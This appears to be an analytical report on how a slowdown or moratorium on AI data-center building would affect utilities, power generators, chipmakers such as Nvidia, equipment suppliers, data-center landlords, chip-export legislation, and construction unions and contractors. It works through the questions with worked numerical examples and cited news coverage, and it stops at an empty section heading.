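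Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* makes a similar count. It adds up every planned project in the nine states where a governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, for a total of 158.6 gigawatts, including 88.4 in Texas, 21.9 in Ohio and 20.2 in Georgia. The total measures where developers have announced plans but doesn't predict how many will abandon them, and Orennia's figure is probably best read the same way.

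Rystad Energy's forecast of actual delays is much smaller. It estimates that a renewed pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, and that another year of pauses would delay more than 10. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts nationally for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad expects them to finish only 121 anyway. Only 16% of that expected capacity still needs approval, and slow construction delays more of it than the pauses do.

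Utilities know that many of these projects will never be built. Oncor had requests for nearly 300 gigawatts in August 2026, more than three times the Texas grid's record peak demand. That month Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused approvals of new data-center connections. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* that BloombergNEF estimated the pause could delay a fifth of the national pipeline. Executives at Sempra, Oncor's owner, said they supported the pause, citing growing public opposition and the need for a lasting solution, according to Penrod (2026), in *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*.

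Their support is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regulated company seldom gains by attacking a governor. Governors appoint utility regulators, as The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) points out. Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on Georgia's utility commission, which voters elect.

The allowed return applies to everything a utility owns. A company with a $20 billion rate base, half of it equity, would lose $100 million a year if regulators lowered its return from 10% to 9%, twice the first-year profit on the $1 billion plant. A utility that angers its commission while fighting for data centers can therefore lose more than it would by giving some of them up.

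### Independent generators, cooperatives and city-owned utilities

Independent generators such as Vistra, Constellation and Talen own power plants but have no rate base. They sell electricity at market prices, so a shortage can raise the income from plants they built decades ago. In PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, they also receive payments, set by auction, for being available when demand peaks. In summer 2026 the auction reached its price cap for the third time in a row and still fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what PJM wanted for reliability, TechRadar reports. PJM's independent market monitor had already named data-center growth as the primary reason for the tight market, according to Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*.

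Generators can lose this income quickly if expected demand disappears. Vistra's shares fell 19% in the days after the midterms, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. Reuters' *Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* reports that J.P. Morgan named Vistra, NRG, Constellation and Talen among the power companies that delays could hurt, and that other analysts expected investors to move into safer regulated utilities such as Duke and Consolidated Edison. Vistra is based in Texas, where the result surprised many people, so its fall may overstate what a typical generator would lose. But the contrast with regulated utilities makes sense, because no commission has promised Vistra a return.

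Generators' interests sometimes differ from those of utilities because generators gain from new demand but lose from new supply, including power plants that a utility builds with a guaranteed return. In 2025, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the generator Constellation, said that utilities and others were overstating future demand. He may well have been right, but utilities could also use those forecasts to justify building plants that would compete with Constellation's.

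Rural electric cooperatives are owned by their customers, and city-owned utilities are in effect owned by residents. Neither has outside shareholders who earn more when it builds more, so managers have less financial reason to pursue a data center that may never be built. But if they build for one that never arrives, they also have no shareholders to absorb any of the loss, so members or residents pay whatever the developer hasn't guaranteed. Many cooperatives are so small that one data center campus could use more electricity than all their existing members combined.

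### Disputes with data-center developers

A utility earns the same $50 million on a new line whether a data center or the general public pays for it, but the difference matters a great deal to developers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts close to $100 billion in planned transmission investment and warns that grid operators could spread much of the cost over all ratepayers, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. Many developers would benefit from that. But a utility whose household customers are furious about their bills has reason to side with those households, so utilities have proposed or accepted tariffs that make data centers pay more. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research center, sees Virginia's GS-5 as part of a broader shift toward charging customers for the costs they cause.

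Utilities and developers also disagree about who should own the power plants. Developers increasingly want to generate electricity on their own sites, mostly because it is faster. Enverus Intelligence estimates that a one-gigawatt campus with its own power can start in 30 months, compared with 72 months if it waits for a grid connection. According to Rystad Energy, about half of the data center capacity planned in Texas is at sites that would generate at least some of their own electricity.

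When a developer builds a power plant, a traditional utility, which owns both plants and lines, can't add that plant to its rate base. Oncor loses less from this because it owns only wires. Many campuses with their own plants also want a grid connection as backup, so the utility has to keep capacity ready that they may never use. MacCarthy and Klaus list how to treat these partly independent data centers among the questions Congress still has to settle.

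On-site power may not free many developers from utilities for long. Wood Mackenzie thinks only the most sophisticated and best-funded hyperscalers can manage it at scale. Power demand from AI computing can rise or fall almost instantly, and these swings can damage gas engines and turbines. Most developers still want a full grid connection eventually.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to take over part of the states' role in connecting large customers such as data centers. Utilities stood to gain customers sooner, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *As Seen in State of the Union* reports that states and utilities opposed much of the plan. Capstone's *Data Centers’ Collision Course with the Ballot Box* predicted that their resistance would put it at risk. Utilities have spent decades learning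 to work with their state commissions, and they apparently valued those relationships more than connecting customers faster.

### Overbuilding and household bills

Consumer advocates argue that the rate base rewards utilities for building too much. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson made the classic version of this argument in 1962. If regulators allow a return of 10% when shareholders would have accepted 8%, every extra dollar of investment makes shareholders better off, so the company will prefer expensive equipment even when something cheaper would do. Regulators are supposed to reject wasteful projects, but they usually know less about the grid than the utility does.

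Investor-owned utilities and transmission companies plan to spend about $138 billion on transmission from 2026 to 2028. The Electric Transmission Competition Coalition, a consumer group, calculates that this is about twice as much per year as the average over the previous nine years, S&P Global reports. The average American electric bill rose more than 2.5 times as fast as inflation in 2025. Neither figure proves that utilities are overbuilding or that data centers are to blame. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that bills are rising for many reasons, including work to protect the grid from extreme weather.

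Utilities reply that a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose these costs are $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours from spare capacity lowers this to 8.3 cents. But if serving the data center adds $300 million a year in new costs, and all customers pay the same rate, the figure rises to 10.8 cents. The data center lowers the average only if it adds less than $200 million a year.

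The best recent example of bills going down is Alabama Power, which has filed to cut rates by $160 million in 2027, mainly because of expected revenue from data centers, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. The cut averages about $100 for each of the utility's 1.6 million customers, though businesses would receive some of it. PG&E aims to lower bills by 1–2% for every gigawatt it adds. Life:Powered is an advocacy project, and both companies' figures depend on revenue they hope to collect. Life:Powered also cites researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, who found that doubling data-center capacity would lower residential prices by 3.5% if household demand stayed the same.

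The Brattle Group, a consultancy, and the Energy Systems Integration Group modeled one very large customer joining the grid under dozens of scenarios in four American power markets. The effect on other customers' rates ranged from a 6% decrease to a 9% increase. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports that the difference depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the large customer arrived as promised, and what the rules made that customer pay. The International Energy Agency does not yet see a clear relationship between data-center growth and actual electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

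Life:Powered makes a stronger claim from similar data. It notes that Texas and Virginia have the most data centers but below-average electricity prices, while prices rose most in California and New York, where demand fell. This is good evidence that data centers aren't the main cause of high prices nationally. It is much weaker evidence of how much lower Virginia's prices would be without them, since California has wildfire costs and many others that Virginia doesn't.

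The case against data centers is strongest where a market sets the price of power. A large-load tariff can make a developer pay for its own substation and even most of a new plant, but it can't stop the developer's demand from raising the price everyone pays in PJM's capacity auction. In Texas, Wood Mackenzie put market prices at $30–40 per megawatt-hour, when a new gas plant would need $78–100 to be worth building. Either prices rise for every customer or someone else pays for the new plants. Households in these markets can therefore have a reason to oppose more data centers even when each data center pays its own connection costs. Independent generators collect much of what households lose to higher prices.

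## Chipmakers, equipment suppliers and data-center landlords

Unlike regulated utilities, chipmakers, equipment suppliers and data-center landlords have no state commission promising them a return on their investments, so they depend on finding customers who will pay them. A slowdown hurts companies that sell chips or cooling equipment within months, because they always need new orders. A landlord with a long lease keeps collecting rent even if nobody builds anything new, and loses mainly on renewals and on sites it had planned to develop.

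### Three years of slower building

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of cooling equipment a year to data-center builders. Materials and other variable costs are 60% of sales, and its factories and staff cost a fixed $250 million a year, which leaves a profit of $150 million. Builders then halve their orders for three years. The company delivers about six months after an order, so its sales don't fall until the second half of year 1.

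A landlord collects $1 billion a year in rent on ten-year leases, a tenth of which expire each year. It had expected to raise the rent on expiring leases by 20% and to open new buildings each year that would add $100 million in annual rent. In the slowdown, the buildings due in year 1 open anyway because tenants have already leased them. After that, the landlord opens half as many as planned and renews old leases without an increase.

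| $ million | Seller's sales | Seller's profit | Landlord's rent as planned | Landlord's rent in the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Year 1 | 750 | 50 | 1,120 | 1,100 |
| Year 2 | 500 | −50 | 1,240 | 1,150 |
| Year 3 | 500 | −50 | 1,360 | 1,200 |

The seller loses 42% of its sales and all of its profit over the three years. The landlord collects 7% less than it planned, and its rent still rises every year. But the seller may recover faster. If builders return in year 4 with the orders they postponed, its factories will be busy again, while the landlord will still lack the buildings it never opened.

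The landlord's result also depends on why building slowed. The table assumes that tenants wanted less space, as they might after a long pause in training. A construction moratorium would restrict supply without reducing demand, so tenants would compete for existing buildings. If rents on renewed leases then rose 30% instead of 20%, a landlord with no plans to build would collect $60 million more over three years than without the moratorium. The seller would lose as much as before.

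### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

Nvidia is the largest seller in the chain. In the quarter to late October 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or about 93%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-center revenue, and smaller cloud companies and other businesses for the rest. A training pause would put only part of this revenue at risk, because customers also use Nvidia's chips to run finished models. A national halt on construction could do more damage, because customers would soon have little room for new chips except where they removed old ones.

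Nvidia's customers can back out of orders more easily than Nvidia can. The company has warned in its annual reports for years that customers can generally cancel or delay orders with little notice. But it has promised its own suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. About $203 billion of that falls in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. If a slowdown left Nvidia needing only half of that year's supplies, it would have to renegotiate or pay for about $100 billion of parts that it couldn't use soon. Nvidia earned $65 billion in profit in the last quarter, so it could probably survive this, but it has much more to lose than it did a year ago.

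Nvidia has also taken on some of a landlord's risks. It is providing up to $105 billion in credit support for a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. That figure is Nvidia's maximum possible loss on the guarantee, not its expected loss. Another $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies give Nvidia a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia therefore has a reason to care whether AI labs can pay their rent many years from now, as well as whether they order chips next quarter.

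AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron said that data centers provided 56% of its revenue in fiscal 2025. SK Hynix said that in late 2024 the stacked memory used in AI processors made up more than 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory. Both shares are probably higher now.

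Memory makers may be less exposed than these shares suggest. IBTimes Australia's *Vertiv Stock Surges 13% as AI Data Center Boom Doubles Orders* (2026) reports that SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. If AI customers bought less, phone and laptop makers could buy some of the memory they now struggle to get, though probably at lower prices. Nvidia has also taken on part of the risk through multiyear memory contracts, which account for most of the latest increase in its commitments.

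Companies that make chip-making machines sell to chipmakers, which in turn supply data centers. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Applied Materials, in California, builds machines that deposit and remove thin layers of material. Their AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest because both report sales by the kind of chip the customer makes, such as memory or processors, and one memory factory can supply both data centers and phones.

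Toolmakers' orders can fall sharply even in a mild slowdown, because their customers buy most machines to expand. Suppose a memory maker has 100 machines, replaces 5 a year, and expands by 20% a year, so it buys 25 machines annually. If it expands by only 10%, it buys 15, and the toolmaker's orders fall by 40% even though the memory maker is producing more than ever. A policy that only slowed the growth of AI computing could therefore hurt toolmakers badly.

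### Order backlogs and cancellations

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, had a $197 billion backlog of unfilled orders at the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). The company expects revenue of about $47 billion for the year, so the backlog equals roughly four years of sales. Part of the backlog is long-term maintenance, including for turbines unrelated to AI.

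GE Vernova's customers have signed firm orders or reserved production slots for 122 gigawatts of turbines, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). Some obstacles to data centers even help the company. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that overstretched power grids increase demand for its turbines and grid equipment, which developers and utilities buy to get around the shortage of grid capacity.

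Vertiv, which makes power and cooling systems, depends far more on data centers and has less time to adjust. It ended 2025 with a backlog of about $15 billion, close to the $14.65 billion in sales that Vertiv (2026) expects for all of 2026. Its third-quarter sales were 61% higher than a year earlier, and its orders more than doubled. In the nine months to the end of September, advance payments from customers rose from $1.81 billion to $4.12 billion and inventories rose from $1.46 billion to $3.29 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Vertiv-Aktie nach starken Zahlen* (2026). If customers suddenly stopped buying, the advance payments would exceed the value of Vertiv's inventories, but it might have to return some of the money.

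How much protection a backlog offers depends on what customers have signed:

- A framework agreement usually sets prices and terms but doesn't oblige the customer to buy a particular amount. The customer can often just stop ordering.
- A slot reservation holds a place in a factory's schedule. The customer typically pays a deposit and forfeits it by pulling out.
- A firm order commits the customer to a particular product. The contract may still allow cancellation for a fee, which often grows as the manufacturer buys materials and starts work.
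- A custom order is the hardest to escape, because a transformer built for one site may not suit any other buyer.

Companies don't always report these categories separately to the public. Trench Group, a maker of grid components that GE Vernova has agreed to buy for $9 billion, has about $5 billion in "backlog and framework agreements", and readers can't tell from the combined figure how much customers are obligated to buy.

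Customers can also ask for a delay, which a manufacturer with a long queue can easily grant and may grant to keep a good customer. If one developer gives up a turbine slot, GE Vernova can keep the deposit and offer the slot to the next buyer, perhaps at a higher price. But if a national slowdown led many developers to give up their slots at once, the queue would shrink just when GE Vernova needed it to fill those slots. Turbines would still have other buyers, including utilities replacing old plants. Vertiv would have a harder time finding other customers for equipment that cools racks of AI chips.

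### Leases and tenants

Data-center landlords differ widely in whom they rent to and for how long. Digital Realty leases large sites to hyperscalers and small spaces to thousands of other businesses. Equinix specializes in small customers. It has more than 10,000, none of which dominates its revenue, and their contracts usually last one to five years. QTS, which the investment firm Blackstone bought in 2021 for about $10 billion, mostly leases very large data centers to a few technology companies. Blackstone has told investors that these leases run for about 15 to 20 years and that it doesn't build without a tenant.

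This last practice is called pre-leasing. The landlord secures land and power, signs a tenant, and only then spends most of the construction money. Lenders like pre-leasing because they can see who will repay them. Digital Realty's average lease signed in early 2026 was due to start 19 months later (Digital Realty, 2026). A slowdown that began the day after a tenant signed might have little effect on the landlord's rent for more than a year and a half, because the landlord would still be finishing buildings that tenants had agreed to take.

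Digital Realty reported in July that, at the end of June, it had signed leases worth $1.9 billion a year in rent that had not yet started. Its own share, excluding its investment partners' portion, was $1.4 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of its current annual revenue. According to finanzen.at's *Digital Realty* (2026), the company signed a record $855 million of new leases in the third quarter, and the unstarted leases now make its income fairly predictable into 2028.

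Renewal rents are less predictable. Tenants who renewed with Digital Realty paid 5% more in the first quarter of 2026 and 25.4% more in the second. Much of the difference can come from which leases expire in a given quarter, since tenants with old, cheap leases face bigger increases. But landlords could hardly charge 25% more if tenants had plenty of alternatives. After a training pause, hyperscalers might compete with their own landlords by subletting space they no longer needed.

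A long lease protects a landlord only if the tenant can keep paying, so relying on a few large tenants is risky. Digital Realty's 20 largest customers have provided around half of its rent in recent years. If a customer that pays 10% of a landlord's rent goes bankrupt, the landlord loses more than Equinix would if hundreds of its small customers left. The risk is modest with a tenant such as Microsoft, which could keep paying for a building it didn't use, but higher with an AI lab that still loses money. Nvidia's guarantee for the campus in Ohio suggests that the investors there weren't willing to rely on OpenAI alone.

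Landlords with rich tenants can therefore be fairly relaxed about a temporary slowdown in training, at least on their existing buildings. Those that rent to AI labs have more reason to worry, especially if a slowdown makes it harder for the labs to raise money. Construction moratoriums raise the value of finished buildings but can leave a company with expensive land it isn't allowed to develop. Digital Realty has both kinds of property. In the second quarter it bought interests in three existing data centers in northern Virginia, where space is scarce, and land with access to power near Kansas City.

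### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia's biggest fight in Congress in 2025 was over who could buy its chips. In October, the Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The act was meant to give American companies access to advanced AI chips before buyers in China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the proposal, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cosponsored it.

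The senators also introduced it as a separate bill in November. Under the text of U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a chipmaker would have had to do the following to sell advanced data-center chips to a company from China or another "country of concern":

1. Publish a notice offering the chips to American buyers, and give them at least 15 business days to ask for them.
2. Give preference to any American buyer who then took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
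3. Certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and couldn't foresee one over the next 12 months.
4. Certify that the foreign buyer wasn't getting a better price or better terms.

The Commerce Department would have had to deny an export license to any company that didn't provide the certification.

The backlog rule could have mattered more than the right of first refusal. Nvidia says demand for its products exceeds supply, so it might have struggled to certify that no American customer was waiting. The rule was open to interpretation, because an order counted as backlog only if the chipmaker couldn't fill it within standard delivery times. If customers had come to accept a year's wait as standard, a year-long queue might not have counted. Still, a strict Commerce Department could have turned this priority rule into a near-ban on sales to China.

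Microsoft publicly supported the bill. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they also supported it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic also backed it, while Meta and Google took no position. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and the claim about Amazon comes from unnamed sources.

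investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) suggests that the cloud companies had a reason to support the bill beyond getting first claim on scarce chips. The bill would have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to their own data centers in many foreign countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have had to pass annual audits, keep most of its AI computing power in the United States, and limit ownership by investors from countries of concern. A large cloud company could probably meet these requirements more easily than a small one. The bill also exempted chips that a company designed and manufactured only for its own use, which would have helped Amazon and Microsoft protect their in-house chip programs. Stigler would expect established firms to favor this kind of regulation.

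Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the GAIN AI Act would solve a problem that didn't exist, Data Centre Magazine's *Nvidia* reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, also opposed the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the bill covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. American data centers had little use for these chips, so Nvidia could have lost a sale in China without any American customer gaining much.

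The House left the measure out of its version of the defense bill, and in early December negotiators from both chambers left it out of the final one. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators on December 3 and told reporters that the measure was "even more detrimental" than the Biden administration's broad limits on chip exports, which Trump had already scrapped.

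Those meetings probably had little to do with the omission, because Bloomberg had already reported it by lunchtime that day. Nvidia also had a powerful ally in David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who had been urging Republican senators to drop the measure since September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The White House had its own reasons to object, since the bill conflicted with its plan to sell American AI technology around the world. Nvidia may well have helped persuade the White House in the first place, but the public record doesn't show how much Nvidia contributed to the result.

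The fight is much better evidence that suppliers and their customers can be opponents. Two of Nvidia's largest customers and a leading AI lab opposed Nvidia, so anyone who treated them all as one AI coalition would have predicted the wrong alignment. But they disagreed about who should get the chips, not about whether there should be fewer of them. A limit on total AI computing power would have hurt both Nvidia and Microsoft, so their 2025 dispute doesn't imply that they would split over a frontier slowdown.

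### What Nvidia wants from government

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that he supports export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he told reporters that China won't accept deliberately weakened chips, so Nvidia should offer it the most competitive ones it can, according to Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. In practice, Nvidia has mostly sought looser limits. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that the company has also opposed separate state AI laws, which Huang said would bring the industry to a halt.

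Nvidia got much of what it wanted in 2025. Trump relaxed the limits on sales to China in July and again in December, after a year in which the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one generation behind its best chip at the time, in return for 25% of the sales. Some analysts thought Nvidia could earn as much as $30 billion a year from them. With that much money at stake, it could easily afford to fund an entire campaign alone, as Olson would have predicted.

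Its success didn't last. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power to block chip sales to China. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In September, Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to get the measure out of the next defense bill, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

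By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include both measures, along with tighter limits on chip-making machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills survived with minimal changes, though Congress still had to pass the full package. One provision would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. This wasn't a typical test of Nvidia's influence, because its standing in Washington had fallen after Huang briefly resigned in November and senators questioned the company's compliance with export rules. The January committee vote, however, came long before those events.

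By then, Nvidia had little revenue left to lose in China and was fighting for the chance to return to a large market. It sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, and had told investors to expect no future revenue from China. A limit on American data centers would threaten most of its existing revenue, so Nvidia would have much more reason to fight one.

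The tracking requirement could also help governments enforce an AI slowdown. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia then announced, the week of a Senate hearing in December, that it would require smaller cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. The software is meant to stop smuggling, but Barnett's plan for a training pause also depends on governments knowing where the chips are, so Nvidia may have made a pause somewhat easier to enforce.

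### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

The governments of the main chip-exporting countries also have a stake in AI spending. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan also exports large numbers of AI servers to the United States. A sharp fall in AI spending would reduce Taiwan's growth, its tax revenue and the value of the government's TSMC shares. Many Taiwanese also think the world's dependence on their chips gives other countries a reason to help protect them from China, so the government has a security reason to want that dependence to last.

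Semiconductors made up almost a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung also sell to phone and computer makers, which would soften a fall in AI orders. But memory prices rise and fall sharply, so a slowdown that ended the current shortage could cost South Korea a lot of export income even if its factories stayed busy.

The Dutch government has less revenue at stake but more control over a single bottleneck. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips. In 2024, the government committed €2.5 billion to housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, partly to persuade ASML to keep expanding there. The government also controls ASML's exports, and has never licensed the company's most advanced machines for sale to China, but it has been slower to restrict older models and maintenance. ASML expects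 China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so new American limits on exports there could reduce its revenue sooner than a slowdown in AI would.

These governments have no votes in Congress, but American officials need their help. Under the proposed limits on chip-making machines, the United States would first negotiate with key allies and then apply its own rules to foreign companies. Lawmakers had already softened one provision so that ASML could ask for permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. An international limit on AI training would give the three governments more influence, because monitors would need to count chips and machines as they left the factory. The governments could demand compensation for lost exports in return for their cooperation, or refuse to take part.

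## Construction unions and contractors

A union electrician usually works for a series of contractors. When a job ends, the electrician goes back on a list at the union's hiring hall, and the union's local branch sends members out as contractors ask for workers. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, explains in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) that if nobody is building, members live on unemployment benefits until those run out.

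The union's finances also depend on hours worked. Members typically pay part of their dues as a percentage of wages, and contractors pay into pension and health funds for each hour a member works. Suppose the members of a local work 3 million hours a year at $50 an hour, with dues of 4% and pension contributions of $10 an hour. The local collects $6 million in dues and its pension fund collects $30 million. If a moratorium eliminates a quarter of those hours, the local loses $1.5 million a year and the fund loses $7.5 million, but the fund still owes its retirees as much as before.

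Apprentices learn over several years, mostly on paid jobs, so a local has to guess how much work is coming before it admits a class. Boilermakers Local 154, in southwestern Pennsylvania, recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants were closing. Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that the local was assembling a class of more than 200 by May 2026. Locals also invest in classrooms. Two Oregon labor groups, UA 290 and OSAEW, told legislators that a new electricians' training center in Deschutes County was possible largely because of data centers.

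Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, answered the common criticism that construction jobs are temporary by saying that construction is "about a string of temporary jobs" (Plautz 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). His members need the next project to start before the last one ends. A halt on new approvals would therefore hurt them gradually, as crews finished the projects already approved.

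### How much of the work is in data centers

The unions estimate that data centers provide at least 40% of members' hours in the Columbus area and at least half in Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), around Washington. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* reports that Local 26 does close to 97% of the data-center work in Northern Virginia, which makes the second estimate plausible.

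Mark McManus, president of the United Association, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that its members work on more than 90% of the country's data-center projects, citing an internal survey. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors, a trade group, said that data-center construction is probably about one-third union, like commercial construction in general. Both figures could be right, because a project would presumably count toward the 90% even if most of its workers were nonunion. About 11% of all construction workers belong to unions.

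Data centers are still a small part of US construction, accounting for 2.3% of spending in April 2026, Bloomberg Law reports. Spending on them then grew by at least 8% in each of the five months to October, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*, so their share is probably above 3% now. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecast a share of 4.5% for 2030.

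Electricians depend on data centers more than most trades do. The IBEW says electrical subcontractors receive 45–70% of the construction cost of a typical data center, although some of that pays for equipment. The union also represents utility workers and factory workers who make transformers and switchgear, so a construction halt could affect its members in three industries.

A local's exposure to a canceled data center depends on what other work its members could get. Local 446 in Monroe, Louisiana, had 500 members, nearly all of them employed, when Meta announced a nearby campus that it expected to create 5,000 construction jobs. Most of the electricians would have to come from elsewhere. If Meta canceled, Local 446 would lose a chance to grow, but many of its members could probably go back to wiring schools and hospitals. In Minnesota, by contrast, unions asked legislators for data-center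 tax breaks because their members were short of work, according to Raffetto's *Minnesota trades push for data center tax breaks*.

Other work has become harder to find. Nonresidential construction spending outside data centers and power fell 3.7% in the year to October 2026, so a moratorium now would probably leave more union members idle than one during a general boom. Electricians might do better than other trades because so many builders are short of them.

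### When a local has too much work

A huge project can also damage a union. Until the 1980s, IBEW Local 995 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, did 90% of the electrical work in its area. Then hundreds of its members left for better-paid jobs at the Riverbend nuclear plant, and the local couldn't supply enough electricians to its regular customers, the chemical plants. It also let nearly 1,000 nonunion electricians work at Riverbend without making them full members. When the project ended, nonunion contractors hired those electricians and took over the electrical work at the chemical plants. Local 995 now has 3% of the market.

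Stephen Lerner, a longtime union organizer, sees the same danger for all the building trades. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that work on the Washington subway absorbed union members in the 1970s and 1980s while nonunion firms took over ordinary construction. He thinks unions should join the movement against data centers. The history in Baton Rouge supports his warning but not necessarily his remedy, since Local 995's business manager draws the narrower lesson of continuing to serve regular customers.

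Some locals might prefer a slower buildout. Baltimore's Local 24, with 2,400 members, expected one campus in Frederick, Maryland, to need at least 1,000 electricians and possibly 3,000. One of the local's business agents hoped the developers would "ramp up slowly". A policy that spread the same construction over more years could suit such a local, as long as the work didn't stop.

### Contractors

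Each month, Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) asks its members, mostly nonunion firms, whether they have data-center work under contract. It also measures their backlog, the number of months of work they have under contract.

| Survey month | Members with data-center work | Their backlog, months | Other members' backlog, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | About 20% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
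| August 2026 | About 17% | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| September 2026 | 15% | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| October 2026 | 12% | 11.5 | 7.6 |

The first row comes from Associated Builders and Contractors' *Construction Backlog Stable; Contractors Remain Optimistic, Fueled by Data Center Growth* (2025). The share of contractors with data-center work is clearly noisy. ABC called the August 2026 share the highest on record, according to Contractor's *ABC Reports Steady Construction Backlog and Confidence Index Gains in August*, although it had reported a higher one a year earlier. The share dropped to 12% in October, according to Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October*, even though data-center spending surged that month. The drop may only reflect a change in which firms answered the survey.

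Large contractors are far more likely than small ones to have data-center work. In September 2026, 39% of ABC members with more than $100 million in annual revenue had such work, compared with about one in ten smaller members, according to Contractor's *ABC's Construction Backlog Indicator Surges to 8.7 Months*. Large firms may therefore depend on it more, though the figures don't show how much of each firm's revenue comes from data centers. A few large firms with a lot at stake could afford to lobby for everyone, as Olson would expect.

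Many contractors that don't build data centers might gain from a slowdown. Some data-center owners offer large incentives to attract workers, which disrupts local labor markets, according to Construction Executive's *Wiring the AI Economy*. A small firm that builds clinics has to compete for the same electricians. A moratorium would probably make electricians easier for it to find, unless data-center contractors started bidding on clinics too.

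Contractors can also avoid some of the political risk. Hunt Electric, a union contractor in Minnesota, is helping build the state's first hyperscale data center, but opposition has put another of its projects on hold. Its chief executive told EC&M that the firm now assesses how likely a project is to go ahead before investing much time in it (*The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*).

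### Counting the jobs

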